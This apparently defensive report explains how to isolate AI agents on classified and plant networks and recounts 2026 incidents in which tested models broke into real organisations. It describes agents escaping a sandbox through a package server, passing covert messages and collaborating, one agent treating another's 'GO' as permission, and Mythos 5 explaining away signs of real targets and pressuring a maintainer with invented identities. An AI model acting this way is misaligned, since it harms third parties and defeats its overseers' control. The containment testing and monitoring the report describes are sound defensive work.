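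The plant can turn most such questions into forms, much as Radiant Mercury's operators can round a ship's position. The agent would choose a pump model, a part, a symptom from a list of 20, and broad bands for temperature and pressure. The guard would write the email from a fixed template, so the supplier would never receive a sentence the agent had written. The supplier would learn that a pump of this model has worn seals at high temperature, but not which pump or when the failures happened.

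| What the agent submits | What the guard can check | Who has to read it | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts order | Every field | A buyer, for expensive orders | The choice and number of parts |
| Question on a form | Every field | Nobody, if the plant accepts the listed options | The type of problem |
| Free-text email | Format, length and known words | An engineer who knows what is confidential | Anything the engineer fails to notice |

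Some questions will not fit the form. If there are 30 a day, an engineer can read them all in an hour, at two minutes each, which is safer than relying on a filter that misses 5% of sensitive messages. Reading thousands of emails would not be practical, so the guard should limit how many messages the agent can submit.

The limit also matters because the 95% figure assumes that the sender is not trying to get past the filter. An agent under an attacker's influence could reword a message until one version passed. If each version had an independent 5% chance of passing, 20 attempts would give a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance that at least one passes, and an agent could make them in a minute or two. An agent free of such influence might do the same to get an answer. The guard should therefore tell the agent only that it has held a message, send the reason to a supervisor, and block further messages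 after a few rejections.

Suppliers' replies need a separate inbound path. The Australian guidance recommends converting incoming files to another format that keeps the business information but changes the underlying data. This can disable malicious code hidden in a document, but it would not remove an injected instruction. For routine replies, the guard could admit only fixed fields, such as price, stock level and delivery date. An engineer who has approved a free-text question about an old pump can also read the supplier's answer and type the recommended part number into the order form.

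## Language models installed inside classified networks

Some organisations install the model on the same network as the classified data, so that an agent has less to send through a guard. Once the model's file is on computers inside that network, the model can answer questions without contacting its developer. Only results needed outside the network then have to pass a release check.

### From an isolated GPT-4 to Maven

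In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had installed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud with no internet connection, so that US intelligence agencies could use it on Top Secret material. Manson (2024) reported for Bloomberg that a Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. Most users at the time sent their questions to a company's data centre, which an intelligence agency could hardly do because the questions alone would reveal what its analysts were working on.

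Anthropic's models followed in 2024, when US agencies began using Claude. From March 2025, the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security users, on other companies' platforms. One platform that used Claude was Maven, which the software company Palantir runs for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems.

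In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over two contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and on 5 March told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Removal was slow because people had built so much around the model. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) describes prompts and workflows in Maven that relied on Claude. Scientific American explained that any replacement also had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified system.

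By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven had switched months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he is not a neutral judge of the models. By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

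GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for more than three million staff, is a separate system for unclassified work. It is approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data.

| System | Data it handles | Models reported in use |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's isolated cloud, May 2024 | Top Secret | A model based on GPT-4 |
| Maven on classified networks, September 2026 | Classified | ChatGPT and Grok, which replaced Claude |
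| GenAI.mil, August 2026 | Sensitive but unclassified | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok |

The portal mostly offers chat, file uploads and customised assistants. One official complained to Vincent that they couldn't build agents on it or connect it to an inbox. That may not be true for everyone, since in July the Navy photographed GenAI.mil trainers teaching sailors to build agents. The same official pays for Claude at home and can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. Such a large difference gives people a strong reason to take government data home, though nothing suggests that this official does.

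### What the developer can still see and change

Anthropic sued over the designation, and the case made public unusually detailed facts about installations on classified networks. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists the undisputed facts about how the model gets onto the Pentagon's systems and what happens afterwards.

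1. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor.
2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test it, partly by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing the answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
3. Once the model is in service, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down.
4. The model does not change with use. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the testing starts again.

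The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The judge ruled in August that the designation was unlawful. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, and Anthropic has asked that court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The outcome of the appeal depended on how much discretion the Pentagon has over such risks.

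The arrangement protects the Pentagon from remote interference, but it also prevents the developer from noticing misuse or malfunction. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic therefore had no technical means to check compliance with its contractual ban on mass surveillance or to enforce it.

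Whoever runs an isolated model has to take over monitoring from the developer. The Pentagon has the staff to do that if it chooses, but it sees only its own use. A developer that serves thousands of customers may spot a new kind of prompt injection when it first appears and warn its other customers.

### The Lincoln Laboratory's case for isolation

In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue that organisations in defence, research and critical infrastructure should run air-gapped models on isolated networks they control. They wrote the report for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US military, and an Air Force AI programme sponsored it. They object to models accessed over the internet because the vendor can see every question and prompt injection can compromise sensitive information. They add that hidden biases in a model could influence reports and executive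 decisions. They cite Samsung, whose source code leaked through ChatGPT, and laws that restrict sending data abroad, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

The strongest argument for installing a model inside the network is that it keeps data from the vendor. If Samsung's engineers had used a model on Samsung's own computers, the code would have stayed there. A contract that forbids the vendor to keep prompts costs less, but the customer has to trust the vendor to honour it. A cloud can also be air-gapped, as Microsoft's 2024 installation was, so the important differences are who operates the computers and whether any connection leads out of them.

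Isolation is less effective against prompt injection and bias. It limits where an injected instruction can send data, but it does not stop the agent from following the instruction. A bias that the developer trained into a model remains when the model is installed inside an isolated network.

| Danger | Effect of isolation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor reads prompts | Removes it, if the vendor has no access to the computers | The organisation's own administrators can read them |
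| The agent sends secrets over the internet | Removes it, if no other route exists | Drives, discs and approved releases |
| A document contains a hostile instruction | Limits the damage | False summaries, and files altered or copied inside |
| The agent can read too much | None | People learn things they have no clearance to know |
| The model makes mistakes or is biased | None | The same errors, with fewer public sources to check against |
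| The model is out of date | Makes it worse | A wait for each new version |

Hostile documents are a particular problem for intelligence agencies because their job is to collect what adversaries write. Suppose an agency intercepts an email containing an instruction for any AI system to describe a certain company as harmless. An analyst who asks for a summary of 500 intercepted emails may get one that describes the company that way, and will probably not read all 500 to check. The agency has then reached a wrong conclusion, even though no secret has left the network. In Biba's terms, the agent has read down, and an air gap cannot prevent that once the email is inside.

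Language models can make errors even when no one attacks them. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, summarises a 2025 paper by Captain Jonathan Nicholson on models that invent facts and whose knowledge stops at the end of their training. Nicholson recommends retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and puts them in the model's context along with the question. Staff can then give an isolated model current information by adding today's reports to the store, without retraining it. However, retrieval also brings any hostile sentence in those reports into the context.

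A model inside a classified network stays out of date for longer. Someone has to carry each new version across the boundary, which risks bringing in malware, as happened at Natanz, and then test it. In a hypothetical case where a developer releases a model every two months and approval takes five months, the newest approved version will always be at least two releases behind. Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month and perhaps every week. The delay matters most when a new version fixes a weakness that attackers already know about. However, a model that nobody can change remotely will still be the one that testers approved, which is a considerable advantage in a system that helps to choose targets.

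### Need-to-know inside the boundary

A person with a Secret clearance may read a Secret document only if their work requires the information in it, a condition called need-to-know. Agencies enforce this by dividing material at the same classification level into compartments and giving each person access to only a few of them.

An agent can undo this division if its operators give it one account that can search everything. Suppose a navy keeps 12 compartments and each analyst has access to three. An analyst can compare three pairs of compartments, while an agent with access to all 12 can compare 66. One compartment might show when a submarine is due to finish repairs, another when a port has ordered extra tugs, and a third when a crew's leave ends. Together, these details could reveal a sailing date that no single analyst could work out. If the agent answers anyone who asks, a junior clerk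 could get that date with one question.

The remedy is to tie the agent's access to the people it serves, using two rules. Let *A*(*u*) be the set of documents user *u* may read, and let *D* be the set of documents the agent has read in a session.

- The agent may answer user *u* only if *D* ⊆ *A*(*u*).
- The agent may write to a shared folder only if *D* ⊆ *A*(*u*) for every user *u* who can open the folder.

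The search software has to enforce the first rule before any text reaches the model. Instructing the model not to reveal certain passages is much weaker, because a cleverly worded question might extract them. The second rule prevents leaks between colleagues. Without it, a malicious sentence in a report could make an agent working for a senior officer copy that officer's files to a folder that hundreds of people read.

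These rules can inconveniently limit who may read an agent's output. If a summary draws on three files that 400, 300 and 200 people may read, at most 200 people may read the summary, and perhaps only 40 have access to all three files. An agent that keeps one session open for a month will end up with output that hardly anyone may read, so it should start a new session for each task.

Training a model on classified documents would make their access rules unworkable. A search system can withhold a file from one user and show it to another, but nobody can reliably attach such permissions to what a model has learned. It is safer to leave the model unchanged and supply documents through retrieval.

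Even if access permissions are perfectly enforced, an agent can combine documents its user is allowed to read into a result that might deserve a higher classification than any of them. Manning's job as an intelligence analyst justified access to an enormous amount of material, and an agent working for someone with the same access could search all of it for connections in an afternoon. An organisation can limit how many compartments one question may draw on and require a person to approve broader requests. These restrictions will annoy the analysts whose work is to find connections, who would also gain the most from the agent.

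Maven replaces several older systems, which makes this harder. Where each old system had its own list of users, the merged system has to preserve all those limits or deliberately replace them.

### The claim that Claude Mythos broke into classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that an AI model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. He was referring to Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it was so effective at finding software flaws. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and Cyber Command, and used it to argue for compulsory testing of powerful models before release.

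The agencies were testing their own defences, an exercise known as red-teaming, but people on social media soon misreported this as the NSA confirming a breach. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) notes that nobody has claimed an outside intrusion. Shashank Joshi, an Economist journalist who had quoted Warner, said it would be a mistake to take the words literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports his view that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

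A US official then gave the Associated Press a narrower account. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official was anonymous, and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Warner's account was second-hand, so it is unclear from the two accounts how far the test got. The cautious reading is that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in several classified systems and may have done more.

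The public accounts also leave out where the testers started. If they ran Mythos on a computer already inside a classified network, the result shows how well the software there resists an intruder, but almost nothing about how hard the network is to enter. If they started outside and got in through a guard or a diode, the result would be much more alarming. Nobody has publicly described such a crossing, so the episode is not evidence that air gaps or guards failed.

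Relying on the outer boundary as the only defence of a classified network is risky. Organisations often leave old software unpatched on isolated networks because updates are troublesome and outsiders cannot reach it directly. This was already dangerous in 2008, when a fairly ordinary worm got onto classified networks on a flash drive, and it is more dangerous if a model can find the flaws in hours. The security advisers quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) recommend strengthening segmentation, isolation and detection now while planning slower upgrades of old systems.

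Installing a model inside a classified network also places it past the defences that keep intruders out. An agent that summarises reports should not scan the network for security flaws, but a capable one could do so if it followed an injected instruction or tried to get around an obstacle. Its operators should therefore give it access only to the document search, and any attempt to reach another machine should trigger an alarm.

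### The maintenance agent on the plant's business network

Suppose the power plant installs the model on its own servers in the business network, which already holds the replica of the equipment histories, and blocks those servers from the internet. The histories that the agent reads then stay in the plant instead of going to a vendor that hosts the model. The agent searches a nightly copy of suppliers' catalogues and sends its orders out through the guard as checked forms.

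The business network also holds payroll records, contracts, legal advice and the guards' shift rotas. If a fitter asks why there is no budget for a pump's new bearings, the agent should not reveal from a board paper that the plant is to close. When an employee asks a question, the agent should search with that employee's permissions. When it runs unattended overnight, it needs its own account, limited to equipment histories, stock records and catalogues. Many companies have careless file permissions that cause little trouble because nobody looks for the exposed files. An agent will search those files, so the plant should correct the permissions before installing one.

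Contractors' notes and suppliers' emails can still carry hostile instructions, and with no direct route to the internet the likeliest harm is bad advice.

The plant also has to test each new model itself. It could take 200 past repairs for which engineers know the right part and check the model's choices. Even a perfect score would not rule out an error rate just below 1.5%, which at 20 orders a day would mean about two wrong parts a week. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in 200 independent cases is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no errors, more than many plants could assemble, so the plant still needs the guard's checks and the buyer's review.

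The plant also has to log what the agent reads and submits, and check the log often enough to notice if the agent suddenly starts reading the shift rotas. A small plant may do this worse than a vendor would. If it has nobody to monitor the agent, a hosted model under a strict contract could be safer for everything except its most confidential records.

Blocking the model's servers from the internet does not isolate them, because the rest of the business network is still connected. The mail server sends messages to outside addresses, and the document system may create links that anyone can open. An agent that can use either service has an indirect path to the internet. The plant should let the agent reach only the replica, the catalogue copy and the order queue, and then try to send a harmless test file out through each.

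## AI test environments that were believed to be offline

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that test environments it had described to its models as offline had an open internet connection, and that the models had used it to break into real organisations' systems. The environments held no secrets worth stealing, so outsiders suffered the damage. Network segregation is usually meant to protect sensitive systems from outsiders, but here it was needed to keep the models from reaching other organisations' systems.

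### The incidents at Irregular

The security company Irregular builds test environments for AI developers. Its tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden data (the flag). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access, and neither company knew. The models also ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released versions, since the aim was to measure what they could do.

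On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a research sandbox, an isolated computing environment, through a package server they were permitted to use. Anthropic began its own review only after this disclosure, on 23 July, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

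In July, Anthropic had used an AI agent to save time when searching for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and so discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no further cases as serious.

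| Model | Effect on outsiders | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was a permitted target and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's live database | Explained the signs away and continued |
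| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (found in August) | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the trouble usually began late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and that logs from a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. These points reasonably explain why reading logs failed. However, the connection was open whether or not a model used it, so someone could have found the fault before the first run by testing the connection.

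### What OpenAI and Irregular reported

*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar incident, which Irregular reported to OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI's model had also been told, wrongly, that it had no internet access. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into that website and operated it using credentials it found. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also breached a company during an Irregular test.

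Irregular says all the disclosures refer to one underlying issue from a single test scenario. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, which says each of the three July incidents involved a different scenario. The open connection made all of these incidents possible, but the clash of names explains only the Opus 4.7 case. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents. He also objected that Irregular's post contained nothing an outsider could check.

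Irregular had checked for real companies with the fictional name but missed the website. It now plans to review its scenarios before each run, because someone may register a matching name after the test is written. Woodward noted that this directly addresses only names that become a problem later, though a second check might also catch one the first missed.

Irregular promised a white paper on safe testing, and Anthropic signed an initial eight-week agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. Neither the white paper nor METR's findings had appeared by early December 2026. In October, METR published a review separate from that investigation, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on Anthropic's own risk report. By the end of August, METR (2026) had also done an initial scan of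 its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same week. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI did not tell the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and no technical control kept them to the permitted targets.

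In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but said several attempts had come close to succeeding.

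The evaluation began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. At Irregular, the earliest incident went unnoticed from January to August. AISI detected its incident much sooner because it was monitoring its network traffic, although about three days is a long time for an agent that works without breaks.

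AISI had separated the agents' machines from its own systems. That boundary held, and none of the agents tried to break through it. The agents were less well separated from each other. One left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found these messages. Two machines with no link between them can still communicate if both can write to the same public website.

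Agents went out of bounds in 8% of AISI's runs. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's much lower rate, because AISI ran a single difficult challenge on an open network, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage models to break limits, but some agents did so even when they had everything they needed for a legitimate solution.

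In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI reports that it has since tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

### Why a false statement of isolation did harm

If an operator tells a model that it has no internet access, the model may assume that a live website is part of the simulation instead of asking who owns it. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet it could reach was simulated. It treated the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as evidence that the environment was staged, and when real security scanners installed the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

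Anthropic at first saw the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models had acted on a false belief that Anthropic had given them. By September it had changed its mind. It showed the results of the original run, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about possible harm.

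Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. With realistic clues just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but its actions did not change significantly. A plain statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet was much more effective. The model then never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

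The false statement probably made matters worse, but it was not the whole cause. AISI had not told its agents that they were offline, and Mythos 5 still attacked real people's work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

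The belief that the environment was sealed also affected the people running the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company usually checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Better monitoring might still have failed in one case. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tried it out, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

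In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realised its target was real. Later replays weakened that evidence, because the model carried on attacking in most of them. Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising that its target was a real company, but it became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, which is still too often for an operator to rely on them.

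### Anthropic's rules for its partners

On 31 August Anthropic published practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and said it was also following them internally. The main practices address what had gone wrong fairly directly.

| Practice | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default | A connection that nobody intended |
| One outside connection, to the model's own interface | Other routes that someone forgets to close |
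| Keys for that interface stay outside the environment | An agent that finds a key and uses it |
| A check of the configuration before every evaluation | Two companies with different ideas of the set-up |
| Boundaries phrased as instructions | A description that turns out to be false |
| Proof that the task has a permitted solution | An agent that looks elsewhere because it is stuck |
| Live monitoring that can end a run | Months of unnoticed activity |

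Anthropic recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the second sentence becomes false and can lead the model to misinterpret what it finds. The recommended wording still prohibits access if the model discovers an open connection.

An instruction to stay within a permitted scope works only if the model obeys it, and that obedience can fade. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into replays of the Mythos 5 run. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when it had just read the reminder, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since. The incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate likewise cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

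A test environment that doesn't contain the model needs a connection to it. If the model's interface also offers web search, the agent can reach the internet through that connection, even if it is the only one permitted. The tester has to switch such features off at the provider's end, where the agent cannot switch them back on.

Anthropic also wants partners to test the boundary. Before an evaluation, the model should look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to get out, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If it succeeds, it should stop and report. When Anthropic examined its own recent evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

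Complete isolation makes some tests less useful. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. Anthropic allows exceptions for unreleased models if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. This condition seems reasonable, but neither AISI nor Irregular could have met it in July.

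### Checking the maintenance agent's isolation

The power plant has limited its maintenance agent's servers to the replica, the catalogue copy and the order queue. The network diagram may show these limits correctly and still be out of date, as a diagram would have been about the contractor's line at Davis-Besse. The plant can test whether an air gap exists or a connection is blocked.

1. A technician sets up a server outside the plant's network that records everything it receives.
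2. The technician sends it a test message from an ordinary office computer. If the message doesn't arrive, the test itself is broken, and silence from the agent's machine would prove nothing.
3. The technician repeats the attempt from the agent's machine, under the agent's account, with every kind of connection the machine supports.
4. The technician tries to make the replica, the catalogue copy and the order queue contact the outside server on the agent's behalf.
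5. If anything arrives by a route that bypasses the guard, the agent stays off until someone has closed the route and repeated the test.

A clean result shows that the routes the technician tried are closed. It cannot rule out an unknown software flaw like the one OpenAI's agents found, but it would have caught the open connection at Irregular.

The result also goes out of date. If a fault opens a connection at a random moment, monthly tests will leave it open for about 15 days on average, and daily tests for about 12 hours. Most of the procedure is easy to automate, so the plant could run it before every session and every hour during long ones. The plant should also repeat the full test after any change to the network, including work by contractors.

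The agent's instructions should not describe it as offline. They could tell it to contact only the three listed services, and to stop and report if it finds it can reach anything else. The agent also needs an acceptable way to fail. If no catalogue lists a seal for an old pump, it should be able to close the task as unsolved and pass it to an engineer. Otherwise it has a reason to look for other ways to find the part.

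Suppose the plant tests a new model with imaginary orders to an invented supplier and tells it that nothing is real. If the order queue is still connected to the guard and a real firm has the same name as the supplier, that firm may receive an order for 40 pump seals. The plant should give invented suppliers addresses with endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. It should also disconnect the queue, because a model at Irregular once accidentally reached a real site whose name was only similar to the one in its test.

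Monitoring should be much easier for the plant than it was for Irregular. A hacking test produces thousands of suspicious events, whereas a maintenance agent's server needs to contact only three services, so any attempt to reach something else is easy to spot. The alarm for such attempts should depend only on network traffic and not on the agent's explanation, which may be both wrong and persuasive.

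If the alarm sounds, someone must be able to cut the agent off, and the plant should practise this in advance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary American guidance that may also apply to organisations using such agents, recommends verifying containment again before restarting. One named person at the plant should be responsible for both checks, even if a contractor built the system. Anthropic and Irregular each had competent security staff, but a misunderstanding between them left the connection open.

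## OpenAI's research sandbox and its package server

OpenAI's research sandbox blocked direct connections to the internet, unlike Irregular's test environments, which had an open connection that nobody knew about. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and had deliberately given its agents access to an internal package server. In July 2026, agents in the sandbox used previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

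### The boundary as OpenAI designed it

OpenAI ran each training or testing task in a separate container, a software environment isolated from others on the same machine. The container gave the agent a command line and programming tools. Separate network rules determined what the container could reach. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that these rules varied by task: some tasks were to run with no internet access or tools, while others needed limited browsing or the ability to install software.

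OpenAI ran Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, inside its research environment so that agents could install software. A package is a bundle of ready-made code, such as a library for reading spreadsheets. Programmers usually download packages from public registries on the internet, and an agent that could not install any would fail at many ordinary programming tasks. When an agent requested a package, the server supplied its stored copy if it had one. Otherwise, it fetched the package from a public registry over its own internet connection, stored a copy and passed it on.

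Many companies with no AI agents use the same arrangement because their computers need no direct connection to the registries, work continues when a registry is down, and security staff have one connection to watch. Some of OpenAI's tasks could also use WebCache, a service that fetched internet content under central controls. For the hacking tests that led to the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said the only permitted use of the network was installing packages through the server.

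Those tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The boundary therefore had to contain agents that OpenAI had asked to attack software, though only the test targets.

### How the server joined agents to the internet and to each other

The package server was a transitive path to the internet. On 9 July an agent tried to contact the internet directly, and after OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, it got through using the server. Lampson's rule for confined programs would have required OpenAI to confine the server as tightly as the agents that used it. The server needed to contact package registries, but agents could make it contact any address. Limiting it to the registries would have narrowed the path considerably but might not have closed it,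 because anyone can upload to many public registries, as Mythos 5 did in one of Anthropic's tests.

The server also connected runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. Many runs logged in with the same credential, and agents could write files to the server as well as read them. On 12 May an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others began finding such notes the next day, and the server gradually became a message board. The agents did not need to exploit a software flaw, because OpenAI had given them the login they used.

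OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs in early July, but agents could still create folders on the server without logging in. On 8 July they began using the folders' names as a covert channel for messages. Blocking agents from writing to the server might not have been enough to stop this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some agents communicated by requesting items with invented names, which the server then stored where others could see them. If a server fetches items on demand and shares its store, an agent with only read access can therefore leave traces for the next. Giving each run its own fixed set of packages would avoid this.

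A rough calculation shows why communication between agents matters. Suppose 1,200 agents work separately and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%, and on average 1.2 agents find a way out. If the first to succeed can tell the rest, that chance stays the same, but the average number of agents with a way out rises to about 0.7 × 1,200 = 840. The real effect was probably larger, since agents also shared partial discoveries. Wijk and colleagues believe the group did several things that no single agent of similar ability was likely to do.

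The board was also a source of untrusted instructions. One agent had paused because it judged that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission and continued. This is much like prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another agent instead of an attacker. Some agents read the board and refused to take part.

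### The warnings from May to 19 July

OpenAI had several chances to discover what its agents were doing.

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The observation did not lead to a wider response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package server | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
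| 5 July | The server had failed under heavy agent activity, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control | OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the server | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

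The decision on 27 June looks like the worst of these in hindsight, because the responders had already identified the message board and knew that agents were using the server to reach other parts of the network. The decision is easier to understand because the agents were taking a hacking test, in which suspicious activity is normal. But the test permitted attacks only on particular targets, which did not include the package server.

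On 5 July OpenAI promptly blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control of the compromised server, and it reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. However, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although two other groups of staff had seen it. They repaired the server but left it connected to the internet and shared by many agents, some of which still had tasks they could not solve. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues studied after the restart began work at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 00:06 an agent had reached a public website.

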